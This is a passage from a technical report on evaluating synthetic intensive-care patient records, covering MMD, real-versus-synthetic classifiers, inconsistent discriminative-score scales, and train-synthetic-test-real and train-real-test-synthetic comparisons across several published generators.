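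If the synthetic and real datasets have the same distribution, a synthetic record is on average as similar to a real record as two real records are to each other, so MMD is close to zero. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD would detect any difference between the distributions, including differences in combinations of variables.

With limited data, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends heavily on the kernel bandwidth σ. The kernel gives almost every pair of records a similarity near 0 if σ is much too small, or near 1 if σ is much too large. In both cases, very different datasets can get a low MMD. Chassat and Guilloux reduce this problem by basing σ on the median distance between records. They also warn that the usual estimate can be negative in finite samples. MMD also doesn't show which variables cause a difference.

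A low MMD is weaker evidence of quality if the generator was trained to reduce it, so testers should also check how the generator was trained. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, added an MMD penalty to the training of Enhanced TimeAutoDiff, a diffusion generator, although they applied it to compressed versions of the records.

### Telling real from synthetic

The last check trains a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. The tester labels equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on most of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. *GenTS* (2026), a software library for evaluating time-series generators, uses 80% for training and 20% for testing. An accuracy near 0.5 means the classifier does little better than guessing. A high accuracy shows that the two datasets differ somewhere, even if no earlier check detected the difference.

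An accuracy near 0.5 is much weaker evidence. Achterberg, Haas and Spruit (2024) point out in *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records* that the classifier may be unsuited to the data. It also reduces each record to a single score, which may hide differences. A generator could also pass the test by copying real records. *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications* (2026) notes that copies of the original series would be indistinguishable from them but useless. In medicine, such copies would also compromise patients' privacy.

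When a classifier is trained to tell real records from synthetic ones, Achterberg and colleagues recommend plotting its scores for both groups as well as reporting its accuracy. They tested two generators, CPAR and DoppelGANger, on diagnosis histories from 18,245 MIMIC-IV patients with ischaemic heart disease. The classifier's accuracy was 0.83 for CPAR and 0.89 for DoppelGANger. The synthetic records' scores clustered around one of the smaller peaks in the distribution of real scores, which suggested mode collapse, where a generator reproduces only part of the variety in the real data. Two-dimensional maps suggested the same, because the synthetic patients formed tight clumps within the wider spread of real ones.

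Some fidelity scores can also fail to detect mode collapse. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* (2025) uses α-precision to measure whether synthetic records fall within the region that contains most real ones, excluding outliers. A generator that produced only one common type of patient could still score well.

### What a "discriminative score" means

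Many papers report the classifier's result as a "discriminative score", but they use several different scales. In *Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar describe theirs as the classification error on held-out sequences, which would make 0.5 the ideal value. But they mark lower values as better in their tables, and no value exceeds 0.5, so the numbers appear to be the accuracy's distance from 0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues define their score as an AUROC but treat values near 0 as best. They have probably rescaled it too, because a true AUROC near 0 would mean that the classifier separated real from synthetic records almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

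| Source | What the score appears to be | Ideal value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achterberg and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.89 for DoppelGANger |
| Chassat and Guilloux | AUROC | 0.5 | 0.926 for HyperNSDE on simulated patients |
| Yoon and colleagues | Distance of accuracy from 0.5 | 0 | 0.102 for TimeGAN on share prices |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Rescaled AUROC | 0 | 0.003 to 0.057 for TimeDiff |

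A score of 0.5 is ideal if it is an accuracy or an AUROC, but the worst possible if it is a distance from 0.5. Readers can interpret the score more reliably if they also have the score of one real sample against another, or at least know which direction is better.

### Shuffling the deaths

Most of these checks reveal little about predictive signal, as the lactate example from the start of the report shows. In that example, 20% of patients have high lactate, and 30% of those die, compared with 5% of the rest. High lactate is therefore present in 60% of the patients who die and 15.6% of those who survive, so ranking patients only by whether their lactate is high gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.156)/2, or 0.72.

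A generator could reproduce every patient's measurements perfectly but randomly reassign which patients died. The death rate, every feature's distribution and every correlation between features would stay the same, but lactate would no longer predict death. The table assumes that lactate was the only feature related to death.

| Check | Outcome left out | Outcome included |
|---|---|---|
| Single variables | No change | High lactate among patients who died falls from 60% to 20% |
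| Correlations | No change | Correlation of lactate with death falls from 0.33 to 0 |
| Change over time | No change | Lactate curves for survivors and non-survivors become the same |
| Measurement timing | No change | Changes only if timing was related to death |
| MMD | No change | Rises slightly |
| Real-or-synthetic classifier | Accuracy 0.50 | Accuracy at most 0.54 |
| Training on synthetic, testing on real | Not possible | AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.5, on average over many shuffles |

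Even with the outcome included, checks that combine everything into one number barely change when one correlation falls. Twenty features and the outcome make 210 pairs of variables, so if one correlation falls by 0.33 and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square difference is only 0.023. In the datasets of Chassat and Guilloux, two halves of the same data differed by more than that, from 0.044 to 0.091. A tester should therefore check the correlations with the outcome separately.

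MMD has a similar weakness. In the hypotension data, each patient has 960 entries besides the outcome. If the tester scales all columns to the same spread, the outcome contributes on average only 1/961 of the squared distance between two records.

The limit on the classifier follows from the sizes of four groups:

| Group | Real | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate, died | 6% | 2% |
| High lactate, survived | 14% | 18% |
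| Lower lactate, died | 4% | 8% |
| Lower lactate, survived | 76% | 72% |

The best possible rule is to call a record real if it belongs to the first or last group, since those are more common in the real data. This is correct for 82% of real records and 26% of shuffled ones, an average of 54%. The best possible AUROC is 0.556. When Chassat and Guilloux ran their classifier on two halves of the real Parkinson's data, it scored 0.587. A dataset with no signal left could therefore look more realistic than a second real sample did in their test.

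The easiest way to detect the shuffled deaths is to compare single variables separately for patients who died and patients who survived. This would still miss a signal that lies only in combinations of variables, and the tester needs a downstream model to check for that.

### Realism and prediction in GHOSTS

In *GHOSTS* (2024), Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues measured realism and predictive performance on the same synthetic intensive-care data. They took nine vital signs and laboratory values, at ten-minute intervals, from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV stays. The prediction task was to distinguish patients with a SOFA organ-failure score above 8 from those with a score below 5. They used 21,000 stays for training and 1,000 for testing.

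They compared DoppelGANger, a GAN designed for computer-network data, with GHOSTS, their own extension of it. GHOSTS rewards series that stay constant between measurements, as the forward-filled real data do, and penalises a lack of variety. They also tested a version with post-processing, which replaces each value with the nearest one in the real data and draws new measurement times from the real intervals.

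| Measure | DoppelGANger | GHOSTS | GHOSTS, post-processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-variable distance (lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| Mean squared error of correlations (lower is better) | 0.0043 | 0.0006 | 0.0033 |
| Autocorrelation divergence (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Cross-correlation divergence (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| TSTR AUROC (TRTR 0.789) | 0.536 | 0.695 | 0.674 |

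DoppelGANger and GHOSTS without post-processing score almost the same on checks of single variables. Yet when tested on real patients, a model trained on DoppelGANger's records does little better than guessing, while one trained on GHOSTS records achieves about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a model trained on real records does. Checks of the correlations between variables do show a difference between the two generators.

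The temporal scores are a less reliable guide. Post-processing improved the single-variable distance but roughly doubled both divergences, making them worse than DoppelGANger's. The TSTR score fell only from 0.695 to 0.674, a difference within the reported uncertainty of about 0.017 on each score.

The size of the gap also depended on the downstream model. The scores above come from a neural network that received both the time series and summary percentiles. With the time series alone, the model trained on real data scored only 0.620, and the models trained on synthetic data scored 0.564 for DoppelGANger, 0.662 for GHOSTS and 0.626 after post-processing. Differences between generators are harder to see when the reference model is weak.

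The benchmark has two other limitations. Its training and test data were split by stay, so the same patient could appear in both. The SOFA score covers the same 48 hours as the measurements, so the task is to recognise current organ failure rather than predict a later event.

### A cheap first filter

Large failures of realism usually go with poor predictive performance. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments on MIMIC-III and eICU, records from the generator HealthGen were by far the easiest to tell from real ones, with discriminative scores of 0.282 to 0.427. Models trained on them had an AUROC about 0.06 to 0.10 lower than models trained on real records. The diffusion generators all had discriminative scores below 0.15 and AUROC gaps of about 0.01 or less.

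Checking realism first seems sensible because a prediction model trained on synthetic records cannot learn what very high liver enzymes mean for a patient if the generator never produces them. Simple plots can reveal such a gap in minutes, before anyone spends time on repeated training runs.

Small differences in realism are much less informative. Enhanced TimeAutoDiff had discriminative scores 25% to 70% lower than the original TimeAutoDiff, but its TSTR gap was about the same. TimeDiff's synthetic records were the hardest to tell from real ones, but they did not make the best test set. *MarathonTS* includes a planned test of whether fidelity predicts utility across many metrics and tasks.

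Synthetic records that fail a realism check can still preserve the signal a prediction model needs. In the study by Achterberg and colleagues, a classifier easily identified the synthetic records, yet models trained on them predicted death almost as well as models trained on real ones. With CPAR, the AUROC was 0.56 for synthetic training data and 0.57 for real data; with DoppelGANger, it was 0.57 and 0.58. This is weak evidence that the signal survived, because even the models trained on real records performed close to chance, which left little signal to lose.

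HALO's odd measurement times make its synthetic measurements easy to detect. If half of the measurements were real, labelling those exactly on the hour as real and all others as synthetic would be correct for about 93% of them. The same flaw might hardly affect a downstream model that uses hourly averages.

Before rejecting a dataset because a classifier can identify it as synthetic, the tester should find out which features make it identifiable. Chassat and Guilloux broke the classifier's score down into fixed attributes, measurement patterns and measured values. The fixed attributes were hard to tell from the originals for every generator. The competing generators' records were identifiable by their measurement patterns, while HyperNSDE's remaining differences from the originals were mainly in the measured values.

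## Training on synthetic patients and testing on real ones

Training on synthetic patients and testing on real ones (TSTR) simulates the situation of a researcher who receives only synthetic records, builds a risk model from them and uses it in a real intensive-care unit. The model will predict poorly on real patients if the generator has not preserved the relationship between measurements and outcome, a fault that most realism checks miss.

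### The procedure

Hyland and colleagues named the method and published the first algorithm for it in 2017. With the real-data reference (TRTR) added, the steps are:

1. Split the real patients into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the generator on the training set.
3. Generate synthetic patients, each with an outcome.
4. Train a downstream model on the synthetic patients.
5. Use it to predict the outcomes of the real test patients, and score the predictions.
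6. Train an identical model on the real training patients, and score it on the same test patients.
7. Subtract one score from the other:

TSTR gap = TRTR score − TSTR score

There are two ways to do step 3. The generator can produce the outcome as one more variable, or the tester can supply a list of outcomes and have the generator produce a patient to match each one. Hyland and colleagues supplied the outcomes of their real training patients, which gave the synthetic data the right outcome rates and the right combinations of outcomes. Combinations matter because, for example, few patients have both low and high blood pressure within the same hour. But such a test can't show whether the generator would get those rates right by itself.

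A generator that copied its training patients would also pass this evaluation, so Hyland and colleagues checked for memorisation. They used maximum mean discrepancy to test whether the synthetic patients were closer to the training patients than to the test patients, and found no significant difference (average p-value 0.40). This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of entire datasets could easily miss a few copied patients.

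### The first intensive-care results

The 2017 experiment used oxygen saturation, heart rate, respiratory rate and mean arterial pressure from the first four hours of 17,693 eICU patients' stays. Each measurement had one value per 15 minutes, or 16 in total. The early-warning task was to predict whether a given measurement would cross a given threshold in the next hour. The downstream model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

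Hyland and colleagues trained their generator, a recurrent GAN, for 1,000 passes through the data and saved a synthetic dataset every 50 passes. They chose the best of these by cross-validation on only three of the seven tasks, because people who receive synthetic data may use it for tasks its makers did not foresee. In the table, "private" means a version of the generator trained with privacy protection.

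| Event in the next hour | Rate | AUROC, real | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, private | AUPRC, real | AUPRC, synthetic | AUPRC, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 95% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Heart rate below 70 | 26% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 18% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Respiratory rate below 13 | 26% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
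| Respiratory rate above 20 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Arterial pressure below 70 | 39% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Arterial pressure above 110 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The paper's abstract calls the loss of performance minor, which is fair for heart rate below 70, where AUROC fell by 0.03, but not for the rarer events. For arterial pressure above 110, the synthetic-trained model kept 80% of the real-trained model's improvement over guessing in AUROC but only 46% in AUPRC, so many more of its alarms would be false.

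These tasks are also easy. A patient whose heart rate is 105 at the end of the fourth hour will probably exceed 100 at some point in the fifth, so a model can do well using little more than the latest value of one measurement. A generator can produce adequate training data for such a model mainly by keeping each measurement reasonably steady over time. The experiment also did not test informative missingness, because Hyland and colleagues discarded every patient with gaps in the data.

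The private version used differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient can affect the result. For a training procedure *M*, any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one patient, and any set *S* of possible results, it requires

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Hyland and colleagues capped each patient's influence on each training step and added noise, which gave an ε of 0.5 and a δ of at most 0.0098. The δ is loose even though the ε is strict, because a procedure that published each patient's full record with probability 0.0098 would satisfy the same bound while exposing about 98 patients in every 10,000.

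Privacy protection lowered AUROC on five of the seven tasks, by up to 0.10. It made no difference on one task and slightly raised the score on another. Hyland and colleagues were surprised that the scores fell so little, because privacy protection had cut accuracy from 0.975 to 0.77 or less in their test on images of handwritten digits. The private generator's intensive-care sequences looked less realistic, with too many extreme values. Hyland and colleagues suggested that this fault did little harm because the tasks were about extreme values. It might do much more harm on a different task.

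The private run also gives a hint of how well a dataset chosen using some tasks works for others. The average AUROC gap was 0.10 on the three tasks used to choose the dataset and 0.14 on the other four. The largest gap, 0.19, was for low blood pressure, and none of the three tasks used for the choice involved blood pressure. Seven tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a tester can copy the design by reserving some tasks that aren't used to make any choices.

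### EHR-M-GAN and the treatment task

By 2023, generators could produce treatment records along with vital signs and laboratory results. Li and colleagues tested EHR-M-GAN on 28,344 patients from MIMIC-III, 99,015 from eICU and 14,129 from HiRID. Their downstream model, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), predicted whether a patient would start, stop, stay on or stay off a treatment over the next 12 hours. Each score is the average of four AUROCs, one for each of these outcomes against the other three.

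The inputs are measurements and the outcomes are treatments, so the task tests whether the generator has linked the two. "Conditional" in the table refers to the version of EHR-M-GAN that generates stays to match a given outcome.

| Database | Treatment | TRTR | TSTR | TSTR, conditional | Share kept | Share kept, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Ventilation | 0.894 | 0.740 | 0.823 | 61% | 82% |
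| MIMIC-III | Vasopressors | 0.841 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 66% | 91% |
| eICU | Ventilation | 0.868 | 0.745 | 0.795 | 67% | 80% |
| eICU | Vasopressors | 0.813 | 0.706 | 0.748 | 66% | 79% |
| HiRID | Ventilation | 0.867 | 0.825 | 0.856 | 89% | 97% |
| HiRID | Vasopressors | 0.878 | 0.814 | 0.844 | 83% | 91% |

The last two columns give the share of the real-trained model's above-chance AUROC that models trained on synthetic data retain. For ventilation in MIMIC-III, the real-trained model scored 0.894, which is 0.394 above chance. The model trained on ordinary synthetic data scored 0.240 above chance, or 61% of that margin. The model trained on conditionally generated data scored 0.323 above chance, or 82%.

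This share is an illustration, not a standard measure, and it has no agreed threshold. It also becomes unstable when the model trained on real data is weak. In the study by Achterberg and colleagues, AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.57 give a share of 86%, but a change of 0.01 in the first score would move the share by 14 percentage points.

Conditioning improved every score, even though the conditions were outcomes such as death or readmission, not the treatments the downstream model predicted. This may be because patients who die differ from survivors in both their measurements and their treatments, so conditioning on the outcome could help the generator keep the two consistent. The effect was large compared with the effect of the generator's architecture. On the MIMIC-III ventilation task, conditioning added 0.083, while a simpler GAN that encoded measurements and treatments separately scored 0.701,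 which was 0.039 below the full EHR-M-GAN.

Li and colleagues used data from the last 24 hours before each patient died or left the unit. Clinicians couldn't use a model this way at the bedside, because nobody knows in advance when a stay has 24 hours left. The scores therefore measure how well the synthetic data preserved the signal in those final hours, not how well the model would work throughout a stay.

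The same paper mislabels a TSTR score as TRTR in its discussion of privacy. The mislabelled score is an AUROC of 0.725 for predicting vasopressors in MIMIC-III without privacy protection, which the paper compares with 0.714 after training with differential privacy (ε = 4). The actual TRTR score was 0.841. Privacy protection therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.011, and the total loss compared with real data was 0.127.

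### Adding EHR-M-GAN's patients to real ones

Li and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of real and synthetic patients. These are the results for ventilation in MIMIC-III:

| Training data | EHR-M-GAN | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| All the synthetic patients | 0.740 | 0.823 |
| All the synthetic patients and 10% of the real ones | 0.757 | 0.847 |
| All the synthetic patients and 25% of the real ones | 0.824 | 0.903 |
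| All the synthetic patients and 50% of the real ones | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| All the real patients | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| All the real patients and 10% of the synthetic ones | 0.828 | 0.845 |
| All the real patients and 25% of the synthetic ones | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| All the real patients and 50% of the synthetic ones | 0.912 | 0.923 |

With half of the synthetic patients added, both versions beat real data alone on all six combinations of database and treatment. The gains were 0.005 to 0.046 for the ordinary version and 0.015 to 0.056 for the conditional one.

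Adding 10% of the ordinary synthetic patients lowered the score on five of the six tasks, and for ventilation in MIMIC-III it fell from 0.894 to 0.828. With larger additions, the score recovered and then rose above its starting point. This is strange, because if a few synthetic patients did so much harm, more of them should have done more. The cause seems less likely to be the synthetic patients themselves than some difference in how the models were trained, or more variation between runs than the reported margins suggest. Gains of 0.02 deserve some caution for the same reason.

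The data split also affects the comparison, because the synthetic data drew on nearly five times as many real patients as the reference model did. The generator trained on 70% of the patients, about 19,800 in MIMIC-III, while the "real" training data in the table came from a separate 15%, or about 4,250 patients. The remaining 15% formed the test set.

Li and colleagues conclude that conditional synthetic data can reduce the real data needed by 75%, because models trained on a quarter of the real patients plus all the synthetic ones matched or came close to models trained on the full real set. This could be useful to a small hospital that receives synthetic patients from a larger one. But a hospital with only 1,060 patients might not get the same result from its own data, because the generator was trained on another 19,800 real patients. A fairer control would add real patients from the generator's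 training set instead of synthetic ones and compare the gains.

### TimeDiff

Tian and colleagues used a diffusion model, TimeDiff, instead of a GAN, and predicted death in hospital instead of treatments. Their prediction models were random forests, two kinds of boosted trees, and logistic regression with two kinds of penalty on large coefficients. They report that models trained only on TimeDiff's synthetic patients had AUROCs similar to those of models trained on real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues later compared four generators and found gaps near 0.01 for the diffusion models, which is consistent with this result.

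Tian and colleagues also ran a version of TSTR that needs no clinical outcome. They trained a neural network on synthetic series to predict the next time step, then measured its average error on real series.

| Training data | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.304 | 0.267 |
| TimeDiff | 0.469 | 0.432 | 0.309 | 0.292 |
| TimeGAN | 0.727 | 0.548 | 0.367 | 0.729 |
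| EHR-M-GAN | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.624 |

TimeDiff almost matched real data on three databases and had an error about 9% higher on HiRID. A good result shows that the generator has preserved how measurements change from one step to the next. It doesn't show whether the generator assigns deaths to the right patients, because the network's data include no outcomes.

EHR-M-GAN did worse in Tian and colleagues' tests than in those of its designers, Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier distinguished its continuous MIMIC-III series from real ones with an accuracy of 0.75. In Tian and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, the accuracy was almost 1. The two teams prepared their data differently, and a generator often does worse when someone other than its designers sets it up. Either could explain the difference, so the table is better evidence that TimeDiff works well than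 that EHR-M-GAN works poorly.

Tian and colleagues also added growing numbers of synthetic patients to a set of 2,000 real ones, and most of the downstream models improved. As with EHR-M-GAN, however, the generator had learned from the full training set, not just those 2,000 patients.

### Two generators from 2026

Recent generators use language models, either to write the records or to interpret requests for them. In *SynEHR*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted language models with four to eight billion parameters to generate a patient's next hospital visit from the earlier ones. Their records are lists of codes for diagnoses, procedures, medications and laboratory tests, not hourly measurements. They kept only patients with at least three visits, which left 1,795 patients in MIMIC-III and 56,028 in MIMIC-IV.

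The downstream tasks were to predict acute respiratory failure, shock and death. This table shows AUROC followed by AUPRC for the best SynEHR version on average and some of its competitors:

| Generator | Respiratory failure | Shock | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| medGAN | 0.648 / 0.283 | 0.615 / 0.198 | 0.666 / 0.178 |
| HALO | 0.758 / 0.397 | 0.721 / 0.315 | 0.778 / 0.302 |
| EHR2Path | 0.810 / 0.455 | 0.778 / 0.388 | 0.851 / 0.402 |
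| SynEHR (Llama 3.1) | 0.828 / 0.486 | 0.795 / 0.405 | 0.842 / 0.386 |

The full comparison covers 17 models but has no row for training on real records, so it reports TSTR scores but not the TSTR gap. If a model trained on real records had an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting death, SynEHR would have kept 98% of the above-chance AUROC, but that share would fall to 76% if the real-data model scored 0.95.

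The lack of a baseline model trained on real records matters even more in a second task, predicting whether the next visit will come within a week, within three months or later. The best macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three classes, was 0.391, while random guessing gives about 0.33. Without the baseline, we can't tell whether the generators lost most of the signal or the timing of visits is nearly unpredictable.

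TSTR scores can still rank generators without a reference. Removing the part of SynEHR that models the time between visits lowered its average AUROC for shock from 0.791 to 0.753. But the best SynEHR version beat EHR2Path by only 0.009 in average AUROC. These results match those the paper gives for MIMIC-III, which had just 1,795 patients, so chance could easily explain such a small lead.

*InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the other generator, which lets a clinician describe a patient in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of values, and a separate generator fills in the rest of the record. The data came from 874 patients at two US centres on venovenous ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs are failing. The records had 35 variables, and 36% of the patients died in hospital.

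Yang and colleagues predicted those deaths with logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, using five random seeds for each. The best generator depended on the prediction model. A variational autoencoder called IGE-PMVAE had the highest average AUROC with logistic regression and boosted trees, while a diffusion model, EHRDiff, had the highest with the neural network and was close to the real-data reference.

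In a second experiment, six generators produced 1,400 records each for ten scenarios written by clinicians. Neural networks trained on these records had average AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.76 on real patients. The features named in each scenario kept values from real patients, so the records were only partly synthetic and the scores partly reflect real data.

The test set also seems to have been very small. All the published AUROC, accuracy and recall figures fit a set of 33 patients, 13 of whom died. A set that size has 13 × 20 = 260 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, or 1,300 pairs over five runs. The two best generators, at 0.7638 and 0.7631, would then differ by only one correctly ranked pair. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.76 is uncertain by about 0.18 either way, which is more than the difference between the best and worst generators.

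### Downstream models, scores and sample size

A TSTR test should include more than one type of downstream model because different models use different parts of the signal. An ordinary logistic regression adds up the separate effects of the features. If a generator preserves each measurement's own link to death but loses the effects of combinations of measurements, logistic regression may show no gap, while boosted trees would show one because they can learn those effects from real data. The tester should choose at least one simple and one flexible model in advance and report the gap for each, since an average could hide a failure.

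The tester should also choose the synthetic-trained model's settings on synthetic patients, for the same reason that its preprocessing averages must come from them.

Studies should report AUPRC alongside AUROC because the two metrics can rank synthetic datasets differently. In the SynEHR comparison, models trained on records from the generator HiSGT predicted death with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.803 for those trained on records from another generator, EHRPD. The HiSGT models had the lower AUPRC, however, at 0.358 compared with 0.389. A hospital that wants few false alarms might prefer EHRPD, although models trained on its records rank patients slightly less well overall.

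Studies also differ in how many synthetic patients they use. Hyland and colleagues generated one for each real training outcome, and the EHR-M-GAN test used as many synthetic patients as real ones. Yang and colleagues generated 1,400 records, more than the number of patients in their whole cohort. With equal numbers, researchers can compare how much signal a synthetic record carries with how much a real one does. Since extra synthetic patients are easy to generate, researchers can also use larger numbers to measure the best result a recipient could achieve.

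It helps to train on synthetic sets of several sizes, such as half, one, two and five times the size of the real training set. If the score keeps rising with size, the initial gap from the train-on-real, test-on-real (TRTR) score was partly due to a small sample. If it levels off below the TRTR score, the generator has learned a weaker or distorted link between measurements and outcome, and adding more synthetic patients won't help.

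A model trained on synthetic records can also score higher on real patients than one trained on real records (TRTR), as happened in the GHOSTS study when the downstream model used time series alone. A generator can smooth out accidental patterns in a small real dataset, which makes the real signal easier to learn. The generator's only information about patients comes from its training data and whatever its designers built in, so a higher score with synthetic records usually means that the model trained on real records was not making full use of them.

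### A test on ward patients

In *Spot the difference*, one of the earlier comparisons outside intensive care, Foraker, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a commercial platform from MDClone on predicting sepsis six hours before it began. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. The data covered 643 patients with sepsis and 1,286 without, on general wards at a US hospital system.

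The synthetic data here were simpler than those in the intensive-care studies. Foraker and colleagues first reduced each patient to a row of 169 features, such as the average of a vital sign or a flag for abnormal lactate. The platform then modelled groups of similar patients and drew new rows from those models, so it did not have to generate time series. The researchers trained and tested a logistic regression on real data, then on synthetic data, and finally trained it on synthetic data and tested it on real patients.

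Foraker and colleagues judged the real and synthetic results similar enough to support the same conclusions because the differences were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than showing that the differences stay within a margin set in advance, since even a large difference can be non-significant when the test set is small.

Two features of the design may also have made the gap look small. First, the platform appears to have generated the synthetic data from all the patients, including the 20% held out for testing. If so, the test patients influenced the training data. Second, the study counted time back from the onset of sepsis for patients who developed it, but from the midpoint of the stay for most others. A model could partly learn to distinguish these two points in a stay, and synthetic data could preserve that difference without preserving the early signs of sepsis.

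The platform also removes rare patients to protect their privacy. In another part of the study, on injured children in intensive care, the longest stay was 73.3 days in the real data and 34.3 days in the synthetic data. The test comparing the two distributions showed no significant difference (p = 0.96), because it is not sensitive to a few extreme values. A TSTR score averaged over all patients might not reflect the removal of rare patients either, although they are often the ones who most need a warning.

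### What a small gap leaves open

A small performance gap between models trained on synthetic and real records applies only to the task tested, with its one outcome and one prediction time. A synthetic dataset that preserves the link between blood pressure and vasopressor use may have lost the link between lactate and death. Synthetic data meant for general release should therefore be tested on several outcomes, including some that were not used to choose the generator.

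The gap may also be small even if the synthetic data preserved only a few strong predictors. The tester can check this by training a model on real data with only the one or two strongest predictors. If this small model scores 0.84 and the full model 0.85, a TSTR score of 0.84 is no evidence that the synthetic data preserved anything beyond those predictors. SHAP values can help to show whether the real-trained and synthetic-trained models rely on the same features, which is a separate question.

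The comparison cannot show whether a generator preserves a signal that the tester removed beforehand. Li and colleagues filled in every missing value in their series before training EHR-M-GAN, and Yang and colleagues did the same with their ECMO data. Neither the real-trained nor the synthetic-trained model could then learn from which tests staff had ordered, so the difference between their scores would be the same whether or not the generator could reproduce that pattern. To test whether it can, the tester has to give the reference model flags that mark which values were measured, and check that these flags improve its score on real patients.

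AUROC and AUPRC measure only how well a model ranks patients by risk. The TSTR gap could therefore be zero even if, for each patient, the model trained on synthetic records predicted half the risk predicted by the model trained on real records.

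## Testing on synthetic patients, and adding them to real data

Synthetic patients can also replace real test patients. Suppose a regulator wants to check a mortality model at a hospital that can't release its records. Training on real patients and testing on synthetic ones (TRTS) shows whether a model's score on the hospital's synthetic patients is close to its score on real ones.

The tester trains a model on real patients, then scores it on real patients it has not seen (the TRTR score) and on synthetic patients (the TRTS score):

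TRTS gap = TRTR score − TRTS score

A negative gap is as bad as a positive one. If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 on real patients and 0.85 on synthetic ones, the regulator will overestimate how well it performs. An average over several models should therefore use the absolute value of each gap, so that positive and negative gaps don't cancel out.

### Why mode collapse can leave the score intact

Hyland and colleagues proposed both TRTS and the reverse test, TSTR, but ran TRTS only on images of handwritten digits. Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.991 on real images and 0.988 on synthetic ones. They considered TSTR more interesting because they expected that mode collapse would not lower the TRTS score.

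Suppose half the patients in a unit are surgical and half are medical, and a mortality model has an AUROC of 0.85 in each group and in both together. If a generator produces only surgical patients but correctly reproduces how their measurements relate to death, the TRTS score will be 0.85, the same as on real data, even though the medical patients are missing. A TSTR test would probably expose this, because a model trained only on surgical patients would have to predict deaths among medical ones.

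Mode collapse affects the TRTS gap only if the model performs differently on the missing patients. If its AUROC were 0.90 for surgical patients, 0.76 for medical ones and 0.83 overall, the same generator would give a gap of −0.07. The tester should therefore also compare how common each kind of patient is in the real and synthetic data.

A small gap for one model doesn't guarantee a small gap for another, and the regulator may want to test models that the hospital has never seen, some of them poor. It therefore helps to measure the gap for several models of different quality, including one that the tester has deliberately weakened, for example by training it on only a few hundred patients.

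### Four generators on two databases

The most detailed intensive-care results on TRTS come from Ibrahim and colleagues. They used the first 24 hours of data from 38,129 patients in MIMIC-III and 113,380 in eICU, with hourly values for heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure. Four flags marked which values were missing. The downstream model, a small recurrent neural network, predicted either death in the unit or a stay of more than three days. Death rates were 8.1% in MIMIC-III and 5.5% in eICU.

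Each generator produced as many patients as it had trained on, with the same mix of age groups, sexes, ethnicities and outcomes. The table gives the range of AUROC gaps across the four combinations of database and task.

| Generator | Type | TSTR gap | TRTS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGen | Variational autoencoder | 0.06–0.10 | 0.13–0.19 |
| TimeAutoDiff | Autoencoder with diffusion | 0.006–0.011 | 0.017–0.039 |
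| TimeDiff | Diffusion | 0.003–0.009 | 0.003–0.023 |
| Enhanced TimeAutoDiff | TimeAutoDiff with two extra penalties | 0.006–0.011 | 0.003–0.014 |

Synthetic data that worked well for training models did not always work well for testing them. For predicting deaths in eICU, TimeDiff's data had a TSTR gap of 0.003 but a TRTS gap of 0.019, about six times as large. Someone who measured only the TSTR gap would have thought the synthetic patients were almost interchangeable with real ones.

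The enhanced generator, which Ibrahim and colleagues designed, mostly closed the TRTS gap. It reduced the gap from 0.026 with the original TimeAutoDiff to 0.003 for length of stay in eICU, and from 0.017 to 0.006 for deaths in MIMIC-III.

### Smoothing as an explanation

Ibrahim and colleagues think the two gaps differ because generators smooth the data, averaging out rare patterns and keeping the dominant ones. A model trained on smoothed patients can adapt to them and still learn enough to predict real outcomes. A model already trained on real patients can't adapt, so its decision boundaries don't fit the smoothed patients it has to classify.

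Smoothing could raise or lower the score. Synthetic patients are too easy to classify if the generator leaves out ambiguous cases, such as patients who die with nearly normal vital signs, and too hard if it blurs a sharp warning sign that the model relies on. The published gaps appear to be absolute values, so they don't show which effect was stronger.

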